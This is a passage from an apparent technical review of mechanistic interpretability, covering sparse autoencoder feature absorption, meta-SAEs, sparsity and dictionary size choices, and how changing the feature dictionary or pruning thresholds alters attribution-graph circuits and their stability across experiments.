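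They also found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent activated on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short", which activated its own latent instead. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general latent usually is, which compensated for this. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect came from the latent's "starts with S" component, since it disappeared when they removed that component first.

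Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates. A larger dictionary may therefore add rare features while making its general latents less reliable.

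### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE treats each column as a data point and reconstructs it from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

Their best-known example is a latent that responds to references to Albert Einstein. The blog post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) lists its six active meta-latents:

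| Meta-latent | Value |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Many directions in the large dictionary are therefore roughly combinations of directions that are separate entries in a smaller dictionary.

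This is good evidence that SAE latents are not atomic, but it does not show that meta-latents are. A meta-SAE is itself a dictionary whose size and sparsity someone chose. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues do not claim to have found the true atoms, and they note that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would relearn the original latents. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein.

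It is also unclear whether the network uses the parts separately. A network could represent Einstein similarly to other scientists and still use that representation as a single unit in later computations. An informal experiment on GPT-2 gave mixed evidence. The researchers removed three meta-latents from the latent for Tokyo and added one from the latent for Paris. This changed the city's predicted language to French and its currency to the euro, while its country and continent remained correct. But adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" instead also moved Tokyo to France, which they found hard to explain. They found the successful edits by searching through all combinations, so these edits are weak evidence that the parts are meaningful.

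### The number of active latents

Researchers also choose how sparse an SAE is, and they usually treat sparsity as a trade-off against reconstruction quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents per input, has a correct value. They find that if L0 is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together.

Suppose two perpendicular features, $a$ and $b$, are absent from half of all inputs. The other half is divided equally between $a$ alone, $b$ alone and both together. An SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latents point along $a$ and $b$, it makes no error when one feature is present, but has a squared error of 1 when both are. If the second latent points along $b + \tfrac12 a$ instead, the squared error is 0.2 both for $b$ alone and for the two together. The total over the three cases falls from 1 to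 0.4, so training favors the wrong direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same sparsity, so a researcher comparing reconstruction quality would have rejected the correct dictionary. Every latent in the L0 = 5 SAE mixed features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

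Starting training with L0 too low was hard to undo. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 worked. In a smaller test, an SAE that started from the true features moved away from them when L0 was only slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, so the problem was the objective rather than a poor starting point.

The true L0 is unknown for a language model, so they propose the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns as a proxy. Mixing makes the columns more alike, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen with this proxy matched the L0 at which small groups of latents best predicted known properties of the text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

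This makes the choice of L0 less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle how large the dictionary should be. The number of features active on "lion" depends on whether "starts with L" and "lion" count as separate features, so the correct L0 depends on how finely features are divided. Raising L0 also has drawbacks in practice. In the first-letter experiments, latents in the sparsest SAEs missed many words that start with their letter, while latents in the least sparse SAEs also activated on words that don't.

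### Choosing a size

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in their smallest SAE, and latents for individual days in the one with 49,152 latents. The smaller SAE is more convenient for detecting any mention of a weekday, and the larger one for telling Monday from Tuesday. No size was consistently best when Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify texts from eight datasets.

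This advice is sensible for someone who wants a classifier, because the task provides a way to measure success, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know which features the network itself uses. For that purpose, a dictionary size would be non-arbitrary if larger dictionaries added no novel latents and split no existing ones further.

The GPT-2 SAEs do not reach such a point. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the reconstruction error by 18%, and the last doubling, to 98,304, still reduced it by 6%. Individual features might stop splitting earlier. A commenter on the stitching post predicted that a weekday latent would split until there were seven latents and then stop. This seems plausible for weekdays, but not for properties without natural clusters, such as age.

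Another commenter noted that a dictionary of any single size will split some features too finely and miss others that are too rare. If so, no single number of latents is right for every feature. Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds does not show which size is right either, since in some models it falls as dictionaries grow.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, keep several sizes in one dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the design. The researcher chooses a series of increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, and the SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its first $m_1$ latents alone, then from its first $m_2$, and so on. Leaving out a small extra term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is

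$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert x - \left(D_{1:m_i}\, z_{1:m_i} + b_{\text{dec}}\right)\right\rVert_2^2,$$

where $D_{1:m_i}$ contains the first $m_i$ decoder columns and $z_{1:m_i}$ their latent values. The first latents have to work without the later ones, so they tend to learn general features, while the later ones can specialise.

The "lion" example shows how this can discourage absorption. Suppose the "starts with L" latent is in the inner dictionary and the "lion" latent is only in the outer one. If the "starts with L" latent doesn't activate on "lion", the inner dictionary reconstructs none of the activation $p + c$, and its squared error is 2. If the latent does activate, the inner error is only 1, and the outer dictionary can add $c$ to reconstruct the rest. Absorption still makes the full code sparser, but it now increases the inner dictionary's error. The inner error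 doesn't discourage absorption when both latents first appear at the same level.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are among the best at predicting known properties from a few latents and at removing a chosen concept, and that their performance holds up or improves as the dictionary grows. They are a promising way to avoid committing to one level of detail, but the researcher still chooses the nested sizes or the distribution from which training draws them. According to the same paper, nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

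## How a change of features changes the circuit

If we freeze the network's nonlinear parts, we can use the edge formula to work out exactly what a new dictionary changes in an attribution graph and what stays the same. The formula is from published work, but the algebra based on it and the small numerical examples below are original calculations, not measurements.

### Edge weights as a matrix product

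The attribution of an edge is the source latent's value times a weight. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write this weight as a product of three factors, which in the notation used so far is

$$w_{s \to t} = e_t^\top J\, d_s.$$

Here $d_s$ is the direction the source writes and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ carries a vector from the source's layer and token to the target's. It is linear because the attention patterns, normalisation factors and any gates keep the values they had on the prompt. With the source directions as the columns of $D$ and the target directions as the rows of $E$, all the weights form one matrix:

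$$W = E J D.$$

For a source code $z$, the targets receive $Wz$ in total, leaving aside constants and error nodes. Now replace the source dictionary with $DM$ and its codes with $M^{-1}z$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. The new weights are

$$W' = E J D M = W M,$$

and the targets receive $W'z' = WMM^{-1}z = Wz$, the same as before. The individual edges are different, because each column of $WM$ can mix several columns of $W$. They stay the same only when $M$ does no more than reorder or rescale the latents.

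If the target dictionary also changes, and its new encoder is $NE$ for some matrix $N$, the weights become $NWM$. The rows now mix as well, and the two graphs no longer share targets at which to compare totals, except for the candidate output tokens, which do not come from a dictionary.

The weight between two transcoder latents at the same token depends on the dictionary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, stress that it does not depend on the prompt, which allows general statements about the model. In GPT-2 they found one latent that responds most to pieces of Polish and other European surnames, such as "owski" and "zyk", and another for names like "Hawkins" and "MacDonald". If a second transcoder had a latent that read the sum of these two latents' directions, its weights would also be constant across prompts, but they would be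 the weights of a general surname detector.

### Two circuits for one activation

The two-dimensional dictionaries from the discussion of rotations give the simplest case. The first contains $f_1 = (1,0)$ and $f_2 = (0,1)$, and the second contains $g_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $g_2 = (-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose the activation is $(1,1)$ and $J$ changes nothing. Target $t_1$ reads the first coordinate and target $t_2$ reads the second, so $E$ is the identity matrix and

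$$W_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_g = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The code is $(1,1)$ with the first dictionary and $(\sqrt2, 0)$ with the second. Multiplying each value by its weights gives two different graphs:

| | With $f$ | With $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Active source latents | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $g_1$ |
| Edges | $f_1 \to t_1$ and $f_2 \to t_2$, each worth 1 | $g_1 \to t_1$ and $g_1 \to t_2$, each worth 1 |
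| Total received by $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Totals after switching off the first latent | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Totals after switching off both latents | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A researcher with the first dictionary would report two separate mechanisms, and a researcher with the second would report a common cause. Ablating a latent (switching it off) would appear to confirm both reports. Ablating $f_1$ subtracts $(1,0)$ from the activation and silences only $t_1$, while ablating $g_1$ subtracts $(1,1)$ and silences both targets. Both results are true, but they come from different interventions.

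Ameisen and colleagues note that in their own tests with frozen attention, an ablation is nearly bound to confirm a direct edge between two latents, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Checking whether the effects further downstream also match the graph is more informative. Even that check would not decide between $f$ and $g$ if each graph correctly predicted the effects of its own ablations.

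Other inputs can help to decide between the two dictionaries. For the activation $(1,0)$, the first dictionary gives a single edge, from $f_1$ to $t_1$, with a value of 1. The second needs both latents, with values of 0.71 and −0.71. Each contributes 0.5 to $t_1$, and their contributions to $t_2$, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel. If most activations lie on the $f$ axes, sparsity therefore favours the graph with two separate paths. Where the two dictionaries are equally sparse, training with two different seeds could produce a different circuit each time for the same network and prompt.

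### Claims that do not depend on the dictionary

Real dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. If one dictionary leaves an error $r$ and another leaves $r'$, then

$$x = Dz + r = D'z' + r'.$$

This activation contributes $e_t^\top J x$ to a fixed target in both cases when the error nodes are included. The contributions from the latents alone may differ, by $e_t^\top J(r' - r)$. Dunefsky and colleagues likewise note that a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges only if the transcoder error is zero.

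Changing the dictionary also leaves each token's total direct contribution the same. A dictionary describes one activation vector at a time, so changing it cannot move a direct contribution from one token to another. In the acronym example, the position of "Digital" sends the same total directly to a fixed target under every dictionary, again including errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the total from each layer is fixed too. Cross-layer transcoders don't guarantee this, because a latent that reads an early layer can produce part of a later layer's output.

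Removing a whole group of latents has the same effect in both dictionaries if the new dictionary mixes latents only within that group. The group's summed output is then unchanged, so removing it is the same intervention on the network, even when attention and thresholds can change in response. Removing two groups that span the same subspace can still have different effects, because other latents may also write to that subspace, and the two dictionaries may split the output differently between the group and the other latents.

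*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which addresses a similar problem, requires an attribution method to give input features the same attributions in any two networks with equal outputs on every input, and notes that gradients meet this requirement. A prompt's tokens exist before anyone trains a dictionary, so their true influence on the output can't depend on one. But an attribution graph's estimate of that influence can depend on the dictionary, because any path that meets an error node stops there.

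*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) finds a similar division for weights stored as a product of two matrices. Some common importance scores stay the same when one matrix grows and the other shrinks by the same factor, but they can change under general mixing of the inner coordinates. A suitably defined gradient norm for the whole product stays the same under any invertible mixing.

### Claims about nodes and paths

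Changing the dictionary can change the number of nodes in a circuit, the number and length of its paths, the effects of single ablations, and whether two behaviours appear to share a mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows a case in Gemma 3 4B where two transcoder latents match the same neuron equally well. A graph built from neurons would have one node where the transcoder graph can have two.

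Changing the features can also change path length. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps, and one path passed through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. With a cross-layer transcoder, the average was 2.3 steps, and latents in the first layer replaced that chain. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. If the model does this, the shorter graph omits it. The two dictionaries also differ in design, so the comparison shows that paths can change but not how much retraining with a new seed would change them.

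We cannot tell which graph is right just by checking that it matches the model's output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can replicate a model's behaviour without error, and that several subspaces can match a given algorithm equally well.

Researchers can make a claim about a circuit less dependent on particular latents by defining the circuit's nodes by function. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after which Qwen-3 14B outputs "an" because it is about to output "accountant". They looked for latents active on the last token that either promote the planned word or have that word in at least five of the ten example texts that activate them most strongly. Setting all of these latents to zero made "an" less likely where it was the correct article. Anyone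 could apply the same rule to another dictionary and repeat the test.

They also increased the group's values while holding the other latents fixed, and the effect was much weaker, so most of the influence is indirect. This finding depends mainly on the choice of group, and it should carry over to another dictionary whose corresponding group writes nearly the same vector. The more specific claim that the influence runs through "say a/an" latents is less secure, because another dictionary might divide the intermediate step differently. Hanna and Ameisen did not compare dictionaries.

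*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve differential equations, offers weaker evidence that broad claims are more stable than individual latents. Matched decoder columns from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. A measure of where causal effects are located was stable, but across seeds of the underlying network. A proper test would hold the network fixed and change only the SAE.

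### Thresholds, attention and errors

A change of dictionary preserves a target's total input, but ablating a latent can push that input below the target's threshold. Suppose a third target, $t_3$, adds the two coordinates and is active only when the sum exceeds 1.5. The activation $(1,1)$ gives it an input of 2. With the first dictionary, $f_1$ and $f_2$ each contribute 1, so each receives half of the credit, but ablating either one leaves a sum of 1, which switches $t_3$ off and removes the whole effect. With the second dictionary, $g_1$ receives all the credit, and ablating it also removes the whole effect.

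Transcoders add another difficulty because they have to imitate a nonlinear step. Suppose an MLP input $x$ is always 0 or 1 and the output equals the input. A transcoder latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ both match the output exactly on all the data. When $x$ is 1, the edge from $x$ contributes 1 to the first latent and 2 to the second, whose bias of −1 brings it back to 1. If a researcher reduces $x$ to 0.5, the first latent falls to 0.5 and the second to 0. The researcher can't tell from the training data which is right, but could find out by running the original network with $x$ at 0.5.

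Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees the direct totals at a fixed target, but not the influence along paths through several transcoder latents. Ameisen and colleagues warn more generally that a transcoder with zero error on the training data might still have learned a different function from the model's. When they perturbed both the model and its local replacement, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Some of the disagreement between two circuits may therefore come from each transcoder's errors in approximating the network. Better training could reduce these errors without making the features unique.

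A graph built with fixed attention also cannot predict how an ablation in the real network might change where the model attends. Sometimes the choice of where to attend is the main part of the computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier word "Sally" leads to the output "Sally". The model probably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph leaves this out.

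Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention by pairs of latents, one at each of the two tokens, but these pairs would also depend on the dictionary. An attention score before normalisation has the form $x_q^\top A\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the activations at the attending and attended token. The weights on the pairs of latents are the entries of $D^\top A D$. Changing the dictionary from $D$ to $DM$ turns this matrix into $M^\top D^\top A D M$. The score stays the same, but each new pair's weight can combine the weights of many old pairs, because the latents are mixed at both tokens.

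Error nodes also limit the comparison in practice. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with separate transcoders for each layer. In each case, the rest began at error nodes. Two graphs can therefore have the same total influence even though much more of it comes from uninterpretable nodes in one than in the other.

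### Pruning after a split

The changes described so far only redistribute attribution, but pruning can turn a redistribution into a loss. Suppose a latent has an attribution of 0.6 on every prompt in a set, and a larger dictionary splits it into three specialised latents. If each is active on a third of the prompts, with an attribution of 0.6, its average over the whole set is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.3 on the average keeps the original latent but removes all three replacements, even though their averages sum to 0.6.

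This kind of splitting occurs in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents from larger transcoders tended to be less general. In the earlier example, the cut-off would do less harm on a single prompt, because the one specialised latent that is active still has the full 0.6. But sometimes several similar latents are active at once. On the acronym prompt, three latents respond to different uses of "digital", and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

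The effect depends on the pruning rule. Yang and colleagues remove edges whose attribution is below a fixed value, which makes them directly vulnerable to splitting. The rule of Ameisen and colleagues, which keeps the top nodes up to about 80% of the influence, can fail in the same way, as an invented example shows. Suppose five nodes have these shares of the influence:

| Node | Share | Kept before the split | Kept after the split |
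|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 24% | Yes | No (three nodes of 8% each) |
| C | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 11% | No | Yes |
| E | 10% | No | Yes |

Before the split, A, B and C account for 79%, and adding D would exceed the 80% limit. After B splits into three equal parts, A, C, D and E rank above those parts and account for 76%. Adding any part of B would exceed the limit, so the circuit loses B, the second most influential component, and gains D and E, which are minor. The ranking would hardly change if every node split equally, so the problem comes from uneven splitting.

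*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring latent occurrences for each prompt, with $K$ fixed. If a latent is split, its parts either take up several of the $K$ places or score too low to be kept.

The influence scores can also change, because Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values before dividing by the total. Suppose a target receives 1 from each of two sources, so each has half of the influence. Another dictionary replaces the first source with two latents that contribute 3 and −2. These contributions still add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5, so the second source's share falls from one half to one sixth. A researcher might then prune the second source even though it still contributes 1.

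The choice of pruning thresholds can change a circuit considerably even with a single dictionary. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same attribution graphs with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. Parekh then compared the resulting circuits by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number found in either. The average was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits of equal size with a score of 0.33 share about half of their edges. Parekh chose the combinations to prune different parts of the graph, so similar thresholds would give a higher overlap.

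In a grid of 25 combinations, the edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those that appeared in only one. This difference is partly due to the pruning, which selects edges by influence. Still, it suggests that splitting is least likely to remove edges far above the cut-off. Parekh's method keeps only the edges found under every setting, which makes the result less dependent on thresholds, but all of those edges come from one dictionary.

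A pruning method can at least preserve the total attribution. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, adds the edges of latents it doesn't expand to an error node, which keeps the total the same apart from some very small contributions. The researcher can then see how much attribution is missing, though not which features it came from. Merging similar latents before pruning would protect them better than merging them afterwards, when some may already have been pruned. But this requires a reliable way to find groups of similar latents, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method that was good enough for all their cases.

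### Paths through several layers

A path recurs in a second circuit only if all its nodes do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an average latent reappeared in about 75% of other training runs. If this rate applied at every layer, and each node's recurrence were independent of the others, a path of four latents would recur with probability

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32.$$

The 0.75 comes from a single layer of GPT-2, so 0.32 is an illustration and not the measured stability of circuits.

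The calculation may be too optimistic, because it counts only nodes. Even when a latent recurs, its edges can vary a lot, because a match requires a cosine of only 0.7. Suppose a source and a target have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.5. If another dictionary's source has a cosine of exactly 0.7 with the original, its dot product with the same target can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, so even the sign of the edge might change. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random deviation would be almost perpendicular to the target's direction, and the dot product would usually stay near 0.35. But the deviations between dictionaries may not be random.

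This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the latents that matter most, because pruning keeps latents with high influence, and in GPT-2 the unstable latents had little effect on average. If each of the four latents on a path independently reappeared in 95% of runs, the whole path would recur with probability 0.81.

Latents in the same path are also unlikely to recur independently of one another. Suppose, in an extreme case, that three quarters of all paths consist entirely of latents that always reappear, and the rest entirely of latents that never do. The average path then reappears 75% of the time, as often as the average latent. Gerasimov and colleagues give some reason to expect such clustering. They found that in GPT-2, the latents with a close match in the next layer were mostly stable. A path that carries one feature through several layers may therefore be more reproducible than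 four latents chosen at random.

A circuit can keep its overall form even if it loses one path. If there are three alternative paths and each recurs independently with probability about 0.32, the probability that at least one recurs is about 0.68. But one rare latent is enough to make a path unstable. If three of a path's four latents reappear in every run and the fourth reappears in only 5% of runs, the path recurs in 5% of runs.

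## How much circuits differ in experiments

The direct way to measure how much non-unique features affect circuits is to train two dictionaries on the same network, build a circuit with each, and compare the circuits. Few researchers have done this. Most studies of unstable circuits change something else, such as pruning thresholds or prompts, and several use units that need no dictionary. These show how much circuits vary for other reasons.

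### Changing the thresholds

Parekh named both pruning thresholds and feature dictionaries as arbitrary choices that affect a circuit, but varied only the thresholds. All the pruned graphs for a given prompt, such as "The capital of France is", came from the same transcoder.

An earlier version of the paper than the one with nine settings compares three. On a representative prompt they gave these graphs:

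| Node and edge thresholds | Edges kept | Influence on the output kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 625 | 78% |
| 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 88% |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 93% |

Measured as before, the average overlap was 0.13 for edges and 0.34 for nodes. The edge overlap is low because the graphs differ in size. Each smaller graph lies entirely inside the larger ones, so the overlap of any two is the ratio of their edge counts. For the two smaller graphs it is 625/6,917, or 0.09. The three graphs are consistent about which edges matter most but differ in how many they include.

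That difference still matters for claims that a circuit lacks something. In the same run, 6,214 edges missing from the smallest graph carried about 45% of the influence of all the edges kept under at least one setting.

Parekh also tested whether the edges found under every setting point to places that matter in the real model. Parekh set half of the model's activations to zero, then restored the original activations at the layers and tokens where the shared edges have their nodes. On 17 of 20 prompts, this helped the correct answer more than restoring activations at comparable places elsewhere. When activations from another prompt were used instead of zeros, this was true on only 13 of 20 prompts, which could be chance. Both tests restored whole activation vectors, so they support the choice of layers and tokens but not the choice of latents, since a different transcoder that pointed to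 the same places would have passed equally well.

### Retraining the dictionary

Li (2026) ran the clearest test that retrains the dictionary, in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents in each SAE and 32 active at a time. Six pairs started from different seeds. For each pair, the attribution graph is the matrix $W = EJD$ of weights from the layer 3 latents to the layer 4 latents.

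Before comparing the graphs of two runs, A and B, one has to translate between their latents. The simplest translation gives each latent one partner. Li also used sparse maps, which write each latent of run A as a combination of latents of run B:

$$D_A \approx D_B M, \qquad E_A \approx N E_B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_A \approx N\, W_B\, M.$$

Mixing the latents of a dictionary changes the edges in the same way. One-to-one matching recovered 0.22 of the graph, and the sparse maps recovered 0.57. Some improvement is inevitable because the maps are more flexible, but a gap this large suggests that much of the disagreement comes from two dictionaries dividing the same directions differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents. If so, comparing individual nodes would make the two circuits look more different than they are.

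An attribution graph normally shows only active latents, which causes a further loss. For the latents active in run A, the maps recovered 0.85 of the graph using all of run B's latents, but only 0.47 using just those active in run B. According to Li, the missing part lies on latents just below the cut-off for being active.

Small differences in feature directions between runs can change which latents appear in a circuit. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two latents, and three latents have scores of 5, 2.1 and 2.0. The third is inactive, so it does not appear in the graph. If slightly different directions in another run change the last two scores to 2.0 and 2.1, the third latent replaces the second in the graph.

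Such near-ties seem to be common. In Li's SAEs, switching off one latent at layer 3 changed which latents were active at layer 4 in 92% of cases. The latents that became active or inactive accounted for 79% of the squared change in the code. In a public pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no limit on the number of active latents, such latents accounted for only 5%. Graphs built from ReLU latents might therefore transfer better between seeds, but Li trained only TopK SAEs from several seeds.

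Another of Li's results suggests that these latents matter less to the network's output than to the graph. Li modified the usual attribution graph so that it also predicts which latents switch on or off after an ablation. On a public pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted code from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li converted the predicted codes back into activations, the modified graph was worse than the usual one at predicting how the model's output would change in a grammar task. The switching latents implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred. Two seeds may therefore differ more in which of these latents are active than in what they imply about the network's behavior.

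Li's experiment isolates the effect of the seed, but it covers only one small model and one step between neighbouring layers. It does not compare whole circuits from the prompt to the output, or pruned circuits.

### Matching nodes without matching circuits

Other studies retrain a dictionary but compare only the latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differ only in their seed. In most of the configurations tested, more than half of the latents that the two transcoders shared were close copies of individual MLP neurons. Making the transcoders wider added few new stable latents. The circuit nodes most likely to recur after retraining may therefore be close copies of individual MLP neurons, which a researcher could have found without a transcoder.

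Even closely matched nodes may play different roles. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of ablating a latent carries over to its match from another seed. On DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with high cosine similarity. The ablation measure seems more relevant to circuits, since an edge is a claim about effects.

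### Unstable latents with stable effects?

The result in *PhysSAE* appears more reassuring, because the latents change with the seed but the places where they act do not. Its networks solve equations such as the heat equation, so each input is a point in space and time. Each of six equations had three networks, and each network had three SAEs with 512 latents. Between SAE seeds, only 1–2% of matched decoder columns had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

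To measure where a latent acts, the method subtracts the latent's contribution from the hidden layer and finds the smallest part of the domain that contains 80% of the resulting change in the output. The paper reports that the size of this part is stable and concludes that localisation is a property of the network rather than of a particular dictionary.

The experiments do not support that conclusion because they measured stability across networks, not across SAEs. The published procedure uses only the first of the three SAEs for its ablations. The stability itself is also in doubt, because the paper reports a standard deviation across networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads may be larger because they also include differences between the physical quantities studied.

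Repeating the ablations with the other two SAEs would fill the gap, but even a stable result would be hard to interpret. The SAEs take the last hidden layer as input, and the output is a linear function of that layer. Removing a latent therefore changes the output at each point by the latent's value there, multiplied by a constant. The size of the affected region depends only on where the latent is active, not on its direction. Two SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty could easily have latents that are active on equally small regions, even if their directions were unrelated. The study also covers only one layer, so it has no edges to compare.

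### Many circuits from the same neurons

Circuits built from neurons cannot vary with the choice of dictionary, because the network itself determines its neurons, but they can still be far from unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this in MLPs small enough to search exhaustively.

One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They tried to interpret each of these circuits by labelling every neuron with a logic gate. A label had to fit the neuron's activations and the labels of the neurons that feed into it. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

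A neuron can have several labels because its activation can take more than two values, while a gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. With a cut-off at 0.5 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off at 1.5 it is an AND gate. Both labels are acceptable if the later neurons can be labelled to match.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to groups of neurons that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm.

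Larger networks allowed many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

The explanations differ less than these totals suggest. Adding a neuron with little effect to a working circuit often gives another working circuit, so the 85 circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms. The labels are a more serious problem, since OR and AND are different claims about the same neuron.

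It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, at least up to four gates, so a network trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations for each. But the problem persisted in a larger MLP trained on realistic data to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

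### Attribution patching on other prompts

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so researchers usually score each edge and keep the highest-scoring ones. Activation patching scores an edge by replacing the activation passed along it with the activation from a corrupted prompt and measuring how much the output changes. Attribution patching approximates this score faster by multiplying the difference between the two activations by a gradient. Both methods average the scores over many prompts. The units are the model's own components rather than features from a dictionary.

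*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how stable the resulting circuits are. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. For approximate scores of that effect, it often exceeded the mean. The ranking of edges can therefore depend on which prompts are in the dataset.

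They then repeated the search with different prompts for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three standard tasks. In the results below, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap of edges | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
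| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling may change circuits the most because it draws prompts with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them and repeats others. The rows are also not strictly comparable, since one of the tasks had no paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable, and their own average is well below that.

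The choice of method had a larger effect in some cases. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of attribution patching were compared by measuring each circuit's overlap with a typical one. The lowest overlap was 0.07, in a task where the model must complete a short story with the right person's name. These circuits were tiny, however. One had nine edges and the other had six, with a single edge in common. The low overlap is also unsurprising because the circuits were poor explanations of the model, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts.

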